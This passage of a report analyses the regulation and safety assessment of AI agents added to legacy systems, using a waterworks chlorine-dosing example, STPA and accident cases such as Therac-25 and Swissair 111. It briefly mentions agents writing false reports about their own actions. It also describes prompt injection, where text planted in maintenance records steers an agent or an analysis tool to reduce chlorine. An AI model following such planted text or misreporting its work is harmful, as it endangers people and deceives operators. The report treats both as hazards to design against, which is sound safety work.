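### Railways

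A European railway that plans a change first decides whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the railway uses expert judgement to weigh six criteria:

- failure consequence: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safeguards outside it
- novelty, both to the industry and to the company making the change
- complexity
- monitoring: whether the company can watch the change throughout its life and step in
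- reversibility: whether the company can go back to the old system
- additionality: how large the change is when combined with recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant.

Regulation 402/2013 does not weight its criteria for a significant change or set a passing score. Suppose a railway adds a model that reads track inspectors' notes and ranks the repairs. One assessor might find the change not significant because scheduled inspections continue and the railway can switch the model off. Another might find it significant because the model is new to the industry, nobody can fully explain its rankings, and a broken rail ranked last could derail a train. The change also becomes harder to reverse over time, because once the planners who used to rank the repairs have left, switching the model off no longer restores the old system.

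If the change is significant, the railway must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do so by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Few codes or proven systems exist for language models, so the railway would have to estimate the risk. Where the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the design target is one failure in a billion operating hours. Nobody can demonstrate that rate for a language model, so the railway would have to ensure that the model's errors could not lead directly to such an accident.

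### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine went on sale or into use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

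If a factory lets an agent choose the speed of a robot arm, the modification is substantial when the arm can now move so fast that the factory must add a light curtain and reprogram the safety controller to respond to it, but not when the existing guards are adequate at every speed the agent can select. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, or for only the affected part if a risk assessment shows that the rest is unaffected. These duties include a new risk assessment, technical documents and a declaration of conformity.

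This definition fits moving parts better than it fits language models. A model that acts on false text in a maintenance record creates a new hazard, but the remedy may be to filter the text or withdraw one of the model's permissions. Neither is a guard or a strengthening measure, so a dangerous digital change could fail to meet the legal threshold.

### Process plants

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Two months earlier the company had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated the forces on the pipe, and that the only drawing of it was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Chemical companies now use a procedure called management of change to make sure someone does such checks.

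In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a procedure for managing changes at plants that hold more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals. Before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety information.

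The only exemption from management of change is a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve with the same ratings as the old one qualifies. A new version of a general-purpose model can hardly qualify, because the old version had no specification complete enough to check the new one against. An owner who takes the rule seriously would therefore put every model update through management of change, including those the supplier calls minor. But OSHA does not approve individual reviews, and a company can fill in the forms without doing the analysis.

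### When AI makes a system high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in the act's Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, exam marking and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

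Adding a general-purpose model therefore makes a system high-risk only if it gives the system a high-risk purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The tool is high-risk even though nobody has altered the model. The classification is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs. An agent is harder still to classify because it might take on a high-risk task that no one assigned it.

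The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

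For physical systems the most important term is "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined it in July 2026 as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent whose failure would create that danger is therefore a safety component even if its owner describes it as a labour-saving tool.

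The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

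### When the integrator becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that adds another company's AI to its own system can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A manufacturer that sells a regulated product under its own name is also the provider of any high-risk AI safety component in that product.

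The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer whose supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, significantly changing how accurately the system ranks job candidates. That replacement could be a substantial modification unless the provider wrote the first assessment broadly enough to cover it. A general-purpose system that was never high-risk has no such assessment to compare the change with.

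Changing one system can also cause harm in another that nobody changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI to score patients' risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to raise alerts on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as substantial. But the ward system sets its alert thresholds from those scores, and it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse. An assessor would see the need for reassessment only by looking at the whole pathway rather than at each product separately.

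Once the integrator becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for that system but must help the new provider. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The integrator may then have to prove that the system is safe without the most helpful documents.

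A separate clause requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; for a large company, the higher figure applies. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that integrators may still be held responsible for failures in technology they have little control over.

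The threshold for becoming the provider of the general-purpose model itself is much higher. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Writing prompts or connecting tools falls far below this threshold.

### AI systems already in use

Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a high-risk AI system that was on the market or in use before they start only if its design changes significantly after that date. If one unit was lawfully on sale before that date, the supplier can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

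The date that counts is when the AI went into use, however old the host system is, because a control system from the 1990s is usually not an AI system under the act. A company that switches on a high-risk agent in November 2027 can avoid duties that would apply if it did so a few weeks later, although the hazards are the same.

The protection may not last long for a system built on somebody else's model. According to the act's recitals, a "significant change" means much the same as a substantial modification, whose definition refers to the first conformity assessment. A protected system may never have had one, so when the supplier replaces the model, the owner and the regulator would have to argue about what an assessment would have foreseen.

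### Who pays for the harm

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data.

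Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where a product-safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and adds to or changes the hazard. Unlike the machinery definition, this one has no condition about guards or safety controllers, so it suits AI retrofits better.

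A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. If a tank bursts because of a faulty weld, the firm that added an agent to the alarm software should not have to pay. But if the agent overfills the tank, the modifier and the supplier of a defective model could both be liable for the full damage, and the victim could claim from either. The modifier and supplier can agree by contract who bears the cost in the end, but the contract cannot remove the victim's rights.

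Misclassifying a change can also make a product liability claim harder to defend. If a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that it was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company that wrongly decided its agent was not high-risk, and so skipped the AI Act's requirements, could have to prove that the agent was not defective.

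### Business software

Most software for purchasing, accounts or customer service has no certification, so connecting an agent to it does not reopen an approval. The AI Act does cover some business uses, such as recruitment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets security duties for software sellers, and the Commission has published practical guidance on it. Neither law provides a general assessment of whether an agent can safely operate a company's purchasing system.

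Companies are left to make that judgement through their internal change control. In a well-run company, someone requests a change, engineers test it on a copy of the system, a different person approves it, and the team keeps a way to undo it. This procedure usually starts when somebody alters the company's own code or settings. It can miss an edited prompt, a wider permission or a new model that the supplier provides through the same connection, unless the company lists these as changes that trigger the procedure.

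Finance has stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their computer systems. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. All but the smallest firms must also assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year. They must do so again before and after connecting new technology to those systems, such as when a bank attaches an AI agent to a thirty-year-old payments system.

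DORA also requires exit plans for outside services that support critical functions. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was an online form. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the risk of losing access.

Companies outside finance can adopt the same discipline, but they will find few ready-made methods for testing the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI covered the model and only 3% covered the full system.

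### The waterworks agent under these rules

The device and railway rules do not apply to a waterworks. The process-plant rule might apply in the United States, where its threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds. A single full one-ton container of chlorine gas exceeds that, but a waterworks that doses with liquid bleach is not covered. Federal OSHA also does not cover many publicly run waterworks.

If the rule applies, variant B clearly needs a management-of-change review, because a model takes over a task that the operating procedures gave to a person. Assessors could disagree about variant A, with one calling it office software and another saying that it changes how the works decides to maintain its chlorine equipment. A review is a small burden compared with the harm from a missed repair, so it is sensible to review variant A too.

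Variant A is unlikely to be a substantial modification under the EU Machinery Regulation, because the agent cannot operate any machine. Variant B is a digital change that the pump's manufacturer did not plan, and it increases the risk of a wrong dose. Assessors could disagree about whether it is substantial. One could say it is because the company needs a new dose cut-off connected to the existing safety controller, while another could propose a separate limiter that leaves the controller unchanged and conclude that the modification is not substantial. They could also disagree about whether unsafe water is a hazard of the pump or of the water supply. The company should not choose a less protective safeguard to avoid having the change classified as substantial.

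Disagreements are sharper under the AI Act. The Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, exclude a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk category because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently. Variant A looks similar. But according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft also counts detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly compromise the infrastructure. Variant A is probably not high-risk if technicians still review every alarm themselves, but the case for calling it high-risk is much stronger if they look only at the agent's drafts.

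Variant B is better read as a safety component, because under the definition introduced by the July amendments a component qualifies if its failure endangers health, and a bad setpoint can do that. An assessor who follows the draft guidelines closely could object that a safety component must protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, while chlorine protects the people who drink the water, but the draft predates the amendments. The company might add that the agent only optimises the dose. Its best argument would be an independent limit that blocked every harmful dose.

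If variant B is high-risk and the company itself put a general-purpose agent to this use, the company is the provider. For this category of use, it would carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. If it puts the agent into service before 2 December 2027, Article 111 postpones the assessment until the design changes significantly, or until August 2030 at the latest if the works belongs to a public authority.

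The draft adds the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to providers of essential services under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same AI system falls outside this category when an operator without that status uses it. Two towns could therefore run identical agents on identical dosing pumps, and only the one with a designated water company would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

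## Find the old system's assumptions and the interactions that break them

The assumption that a trained person would choose the chlorine dose is easy to spot, and Variant B of the waterworks agent breaks it. A control system of that age depends on many other assumptions, and its documents may mention few of them, because engineers rarely write down what everyone on a project finds obvious.

The company therefore has to list what the host's designers took for granted, then look for ways the agent, the old equipment and the staff could cause harm together while each works correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such events system failures and count the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the MCAS crashes among them. They say these failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. AI makes this mistake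 easier to make, because a language model can take in text from anywhere in an organisation.

### The assumption register

An assumption register lists the conditions that must hold for the host's old safety evidence to remain valid. For each condition, the company records where it comes from, what the retrofit does to it and who will check it. With invented figures, part of the register for variant B might look like this:

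| Question | What the 1990s designers took for granted | What variant B changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the commands? | A trained operator at the control-room screen | An agent gives them through an account of its own |
| How often? | About twice a day | 50 times a day, or every 29 minutes on average |
| In what range? | The controller accepts 0 to 10 milligrams of chlorine per litre, but operators stay between 0.8 and 1.6 | The agent can enter anything the controller accepts |
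| On what information? | The display, and whatever operators see and hear around the works | Sensor readings and maintenance records, including text written by outsiders |
| Which barriers stop a bad command? | Alarms for high and low chlorine, and an operator who responds | The alarms still sound, but operators may leave them to the agent |
| Which hardware prevents harm without anyone noticing? | A small chlorine tank that staff refill by hand each day | Nothing yet |

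The entry on frequency matters because a change in dose takes time to show up in the measurements. Suppose water takes 40 minutes to flow from the dosing pump to the analyser, the instrument that measures chlorine. Operators who changed the dose twice a day saw the result of each change before they made the next, so nobody needed a rule about waiting. The agent will often act before its last change has reached the analyser.

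The small tank limits an overdose because it would run dry if the pump ran at full speed all night. This is easy to overlook because staff may think of refilling the tank only as a chore. A year after installing the agent, the company might automate the refilling to save labour, which would remove this limit on the agent's worst mistake without any change to the agent.

Drawings and manuals give the ranges and speeds the system was designed for. Long-serving operators know things the manuals omit, such as which reading they ignore after a storm. Records of blown fuses, tripped breakers and refused commands show which barriers have been triggered. If an interlock (a device that blocks an action unless set conditions hold) trips every month, the company needs to know what the interlock has been preventing before changing anything that feeds into it.

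### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

AECL developed the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to existing hardware designs, and both machines kept their hardware protections. For the Therac-25, the company relied more on the computer and decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks, according to Leveson's *Safeware*. It also reused software from the earlier machines. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained some Therac-20 routines until someone found a bug in the Therac-20 related to one of the Therac-25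 accidents.

That bug appeared when operators edited entries quickly. At a clinic in Texas in 1986, an experienced operator corrected a treatment entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction, and the patient received an overdose. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on in such cases, so the fault was only a nuisance. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, it led students to blow the machine's fuses repeatedly.

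Years of safe use of the Therac-20 were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, not about the software alone. The same applies to an agent with a good record from other customers, whose equipment may have had protections that the waterworks lacks. An agent can also enter data faster than any operator, so it could regularly trigger timing faults in old software that people almost never trigger.

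A register should also record whether each barrier depends on software. Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25* notes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. If the agent can reach that software, the backup is not independent of the agent.

Coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, which is unusual. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents have involved errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, which matches Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft accidents.

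### How STPA works

Analysts using traditional methods such as failure mode and effects analysis consider each part and what happens if it breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify when each command would be dangerous, even if nothing has broken.

The method treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a program or an agent) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to form a picture of the state of the process, called the process model. Accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, according to the training slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*.

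*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as touchdown. The computer then has a false process model in which the craft is on the ground, so it switches off the thrusters and the craft falls. This probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. According to slides from INCOSE, a systems-engineering society, the engines stopped at a height of 40 metres. An analysis of broken parts would have found little, because this kind of accident can happen without any part breaking.

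STPA has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*).

### Losses and control structure at the waterworks

The company begins with the losses it wants to prevent. For variant B, these are illness or injury from the water, an interruption of the town's supply, and injury to staff who handle chlorine. It then names the hazards, including water leaving the works with too little or too much chlorine.

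The company also has to decide where the system ends. The boundary should include the maintenance records that the agent reads and the supplier that can replace the model, which the company would miss if it considered only the agent, the controller and the pump.

The next step is to map who or what can command what, and what feedback comes back:

- Operators can set the dose, switch the controller to manual, and instruct or pause the agent.
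- The agent can set the dose and draft work orders.
- The controller sets the pump's speed from the dose setpoint and the flow of water.
- Technicians repair the pump and the analyser, and write the maintenance records.
- The supplier can change the model.
- The analyser's readings go to the operators and the agent.

The map shows that operators and the agent can both set the dose, and that there is no rule for whose setting applies if they disagree. It also includes the link between maintenance records and the dose, which the company discovered when it classified the change.

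If operators rely on the agent's own account of what it has done, they could be misled, as a reader could be by the false reports that Joo and Kim's agents wrote about their air-handling plant. The map should therefore include feedback that shows operators the setpoint directly from the controller.

### Unsafe control actions and their causes

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when safety requires it, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Analysts check every command on the map against all four. For the agent's power to set the dose, the results could include these:

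| Type | Unsafe control action | Scenario behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not raise the dose when heavy rain makes the river water dirtier. | The connection to the model's supplier is down. Operators assume that the agent is managing the dose, and no alarm exists for a missing command. |
| Given when unsafe | The agent lowers the dose when chlorine is already near the minimum. | A contractor pastes a service report into the maintenance records. It includes an instruction to reduce chlorine, meant for another site, and the agent follows it. |
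| Given when unsafe | The agent overwrites a dose that an operator has just set by hand. | The old screen keeps the last value entered and does not show who entered it. The agent is working from readings taken before the operator stepped in. |
| Too early | The agent raises the dose again before the last increase has reached the analyser. | The agent's instructions do not mention the 40-minute delay, so it takes the unchanged reading as a sign that the first increase was too small. |
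| Too long | The agent keeps a temporary high dose after staff have finished disinfecting a pipe. | The technician reports the end of the job by phone. The work order stays open, so the agent treats the job as unfinished. |

The contractor's report is an accidental prompt injection. An attacker could do the same on purpose, so the analysis is useful for security as well as safety.

The early command shows how harm can arise from ordinary behaviour, even when the pump, controller, analyser and agent would all pass their own tests. Suppose the target reading is 1.0 milligrams per litre and the analyser shows 0.8 at noon. The agent raises the dose by 0.2. At 12:29 the reading is still 0.8, so the agent adds another 0.2. The first increase reaches the analyser at 12:40 and the second at 13:09, which takes the reading to 1.2. The agent then makes the same mistake when lowering the dose. Just before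 15:00 the reading is back at 0.8, and the agent starts raising the dose again. Doubling the starting error would double the size of the swings.

Each unsafe control action becomes a requirement. One could be that the agent must not change the dose until its last change has reached the analyser. With a 40-minute delay, that allows at most 36 changes a day, fewer than the 50 the company planned. Alternatively, conventional software could calculate the effect of changes that have not yet reached the analyser and include it in the reading the agent receives. This allows all 50 changes but adds a part that the company also has to analyse.

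A capable model might allow for the delay without being told about it, but the company should not rely on that. It should describe the delay in the agent's reference text and still enforce the requirement outside the model.

### Swissair flight 111

On September 2, 1998, a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia after a fire above the cockpit ceiling. All 229 people on board died. The airline had recently added a passenger entertainment system.

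The MD-11's designers had put non-essential cabin equipment on a group of power lines called cabin buses. Pilots could cut power to all of them with one switch, and Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin began with that switch. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the firms that installed the entertainment system first intended to use the cabin buses. These could not supply enough power for the planned 257 seats, so the installers drew most of the system's power from a different line, which the cabin switch did not control.

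The installers could have added a relay that turned the system off with the cabin switch, or asked for a flight manual supplement telling pilots how to turn it off separately. They did neither, and the pilots probably did not know that the system would stay on.

The investigators' conclusions about the fire were careful:

- The fire most likely started when an electrical arc ignited the flammable covering of nearby insulation blankets.
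- They found an arc on one of the entertainment system's power cables and placed it in the area where the fire most likely began. They judged that it was probably associated with the start of the fire.
- They could not conclude that this arc started the fire by itself. At least one other wire was probably involved, and it could have belonged to the entertainment system or to the aircraft.
- They could not determine what had damaged the cable's insulation.
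- They found no link between the choice of power line and the start or spread of the fire. The pilots used the cabin switch about 13 minutes after they first noticed a smell, when the fire was already burning.

The evidence therefore does not establish that the entertainment system caused the crash, and there is even less support for blaming the switch. The board's first finding on causes was that certification standards had allowed flammable materials in the aircraft. The board classed the switch's wiring as a "latent unsafe condition", a defect that could have contributed to a different accident.

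The approval process missed that defect because the safety analysis concentrated on what would happen if the system failed, in which case passengers would lose their films. The certifying firm described the system as "non-essential, non-required". The installers tested for electromagnetic interference and for system failure, but neither test could show whether the system would stay on when the pilots needed it off. An STPA analyst would have reached that question by listing the cabin switch as a command and asking when it might not take effect.

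Three firms also shared the work. Swissair hired one to manage the project, that firm hired a second to do much of the work, and the second hired a third to certify it. The third firm's letter to the FAA still appeared to describe the original power plan. In an FAA survey of similar entertainment systems, about 10% also had approved designs that kept crews from cutting the system's power without interfering with essential equipment.

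The cabin switch also turned off the fans that recirculated the cabin air, which reversed the airflow above the front of the cabin. The investigators thought it likely that hot gases then moved forward towards the cockpit. This interaction was part of the original aircraft and had nothing to do with the retrofit. An assumption register for the checklist would have needed to include the direction of the airflow as well as the supply of power.

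### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system that Uber had added to the car was in control, and a test driver sat behind the wheel.

The Volvo XC90 came with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. Turning on Uber's automated driving system disabled it. The NTSB gives two reasons in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so either system might have misread signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between braking commands from the two systems.

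Uber's system did not fully replace what it disabled. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent the crash.

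Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the limit of the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

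The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors and found that disabling Volvo's systems had removed a layer of safety. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Those trips are weak evidence that the cars were safe without Volvo's systems, because those systems matter only when everything else fails.

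Uber restarted testing nine months later with Volvo's braking switched on alongside its own system. To resolve the conflict between them, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo when each system would have priority.

Unlike the installers at Swissair, Uber's engineers knew about the interaction. They dealt with it by removing a safeguard, and nobody adequately assessed the hazards of removing it. An assumption register helps in such cases only if it covers fixes as well as the original retrofit.

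### Four patterns to look for

The accidents share patterns that an assessor can use as prompts when checking the control map.

| Pattern | Example | What it could look like in variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Two radar systems used the same frequencies in Tempe. | The agent requests readings so often that it slows the 1990s network and delays the alarms. |
| Removed barrier | AECL left out interlocks, and Uber disabled Volvo's braking. | The company silences a frequent alarm because the agent reads it anyway. |
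| Two controllers | Volvo's brake module could not choose between two braking commands. | An operator and the agent both set the dose. |
| Hidden dependency | The cabin switch on the MD-11 also reversed the airflow. | A technician's note changes the dose. |

One pattern often leads to another. In Tempe, Uber removed a barrier because of a shared resource and two controllers. A waterworks could also remove a barrier by locking operators out of the dose screen to stop them from conflicting with the agent.

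The hardest dependencies to find are those that may not appear on any drawing of the control system. Some are physical, as on the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, where leaking fuel probably reached a hot pipe. Others are in forgotten software, such as the unused trading code that a new release reactivated at Knight Capital. To find them, people have to walk along the pipes and cables, and read the old code or watch what it does on a test copy.

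### The evidence for STPA, its cost and its blind spots

Thomas (2020), one of STPA's developers, says in an earlier version of *STPA Introduction* that the method can help anticipate dangers from software, human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. According to the INCOSE slides, STPA covers unsafe scenarios that involve no unreliable part, while failure mode and effects analysis does not.

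This claim is logically sound, because a method that begins with broken parts does not prompt an analyst to examine parts that work. It also has some practical support. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

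These cases show that STPA can find new hazards, but they don't show how much the method itself contributed. A fresh team might have found some of the same hazards with any careful procedure. A fair test would give the same system to equally skilled teams using different methods, then compare their findings with each other and with later accidents. Applying STPA to old accidents is weaker evidence because the analyst already knows where to look. The same weakness applies to the claim that STPA would have exposed the Swissair switch, although the analysis takes only a few steps to reach it.

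STPA takes a lot of work. A small system with ten commands has 40 combinations of command and type to consider. Each unsafe one can have several scenarios, and a new permission for the agent adds more. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* by Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describes the effort STPA requires as the main constraint on its use but gives no figures. For the waterworks, a few days of work by people who know the plant would be well worth it to find the 40-minute delay. A company with hundreds of agents would have to group similar ones and save the full analysis for those that can do serious harm.

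The method also has limits. Its results depend on the control map, so a connection missing from the map will probably be missing from the hazards. It gives no probabilities, so the company must decide by other means whether a bad maintenance note deserves more attention than a lost connection. It does not naturally reveal that a cable lies next to flammable material, which was central to the Swissair fire. The company still needs traditional analysis of failed parts and a physical inspection.

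The last step, building scenarios, is the least settled. Thomas presented a more formal way to do it, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly because reviewers needed a way to find gaps. Thomas's method helps check whether analysts have covered the scenarios that follow from the map, but it cannot prove that the map is complete.

Language models make that step even harder. An engineer can read a conventional controller's program and see which variables make up its process model, but a language model has no such list of variables. Although analysts can control its inputs and test its outputs, they can only guess at many of the ways it might misread a situation.

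### Using language models to do the analysis

Because STPA is systematic and tedious, it is an obvious task for a language model, and Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses one to do it. For every command on the control map, the tool creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. Models from five suppliers listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

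This makes the third step thorough, but the model writes the losses, the hazards and the control map freely. If the model omits the maintenance records from the map, the tool creates no slots for them. A long list can then look complete even though it leaves out a whole part of the system.

The paper also lists ways such tools can fail, including citing safety standards that do not exist, writing requirements too vague to test, and keeping no record of which model produced the result. The tool checks for several of these faults and blocks the finished report until an engineer fixes them or gives a written reason for overriding the check. To test whether models could find the weaknesses of AI-assisted tools, the researchers had them analyse the tool itself. A pair of strong models recovered all eight rules that govern the tool's operation, while a weaker pair recovered three. The test looked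 for matching words in the output, so it gives little evidence of whether either pair would find an unfamiliar hazard in a real plant.

One of those eight rules concerns attacks on the analysis. A tampered system description could steer the model away from a hazard. If the waterworks' agent and the analysis tool read the same maintenance records, one sentence planted in them could mislead both.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites older work by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to their accuracy.

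Siddique's main concern would remain even if the errors became rare. An engineer who starts from an AI's draft may spend the time checking its contents and never think of what is missing. The engineer may also doubt a hazard that the AI did not list, and managers, seeing a draft appear in minutes, may allow less time for the work. Siddique estimates that engineers in this position spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification. Siddique did not measure this figure, and the mathematical model built on it is still theoretical, but the underlying tendency to rely on automated advice is well documented in other fields.

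The remedy takes little enough effort to adopt without waiting for proof. Siddique describes two arrangements that protect the engineers' own thinking. In one, people and the AI analyse the system separately and a lead analyst merges the results. In the other, people complete their analysis first and then ask the AI what they have missed. The second suits a small waterworks, where operators and engineers would write the register and draw the control map themselves. A model would then search for missing connections and fill in the many combinations of command and type. The staff would have to check each addition against the plant, because the model cannot observe details such as a tank that someone refills by hand.

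## Check what the change does to the operators

In variant B, the waterworks company can write a rule for whether the operator's or the agent's chlorine setting prevails, but the rule will not help if the people in the control room don't know it or can't tell who is in control at that moment. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes equipment is in one mode while it is in another, so a sensible action has the wrong effect or none.

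Retrofits make mode confusion more likely because operators keep the habits they learned on the old equipment. Mode confusion contributed to accidents on two ships whose owners had replaced the steering controls. Neither ship used general-purpose AI, and the steering machinery worked on both.

### USS John S. McCain

The McCain is a US Navy destroyer that entered service in 1994. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the Navy installed a complex computerised navigation system about a year before the ship's accident. The crew then steered and set the throttles through touchscreens.

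The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* describe the John S McCain entering the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn on August 21, 2017. At 5:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and work the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the crew to transfer throttle control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. While doing this, someone accidentally transferred steering control there as well.

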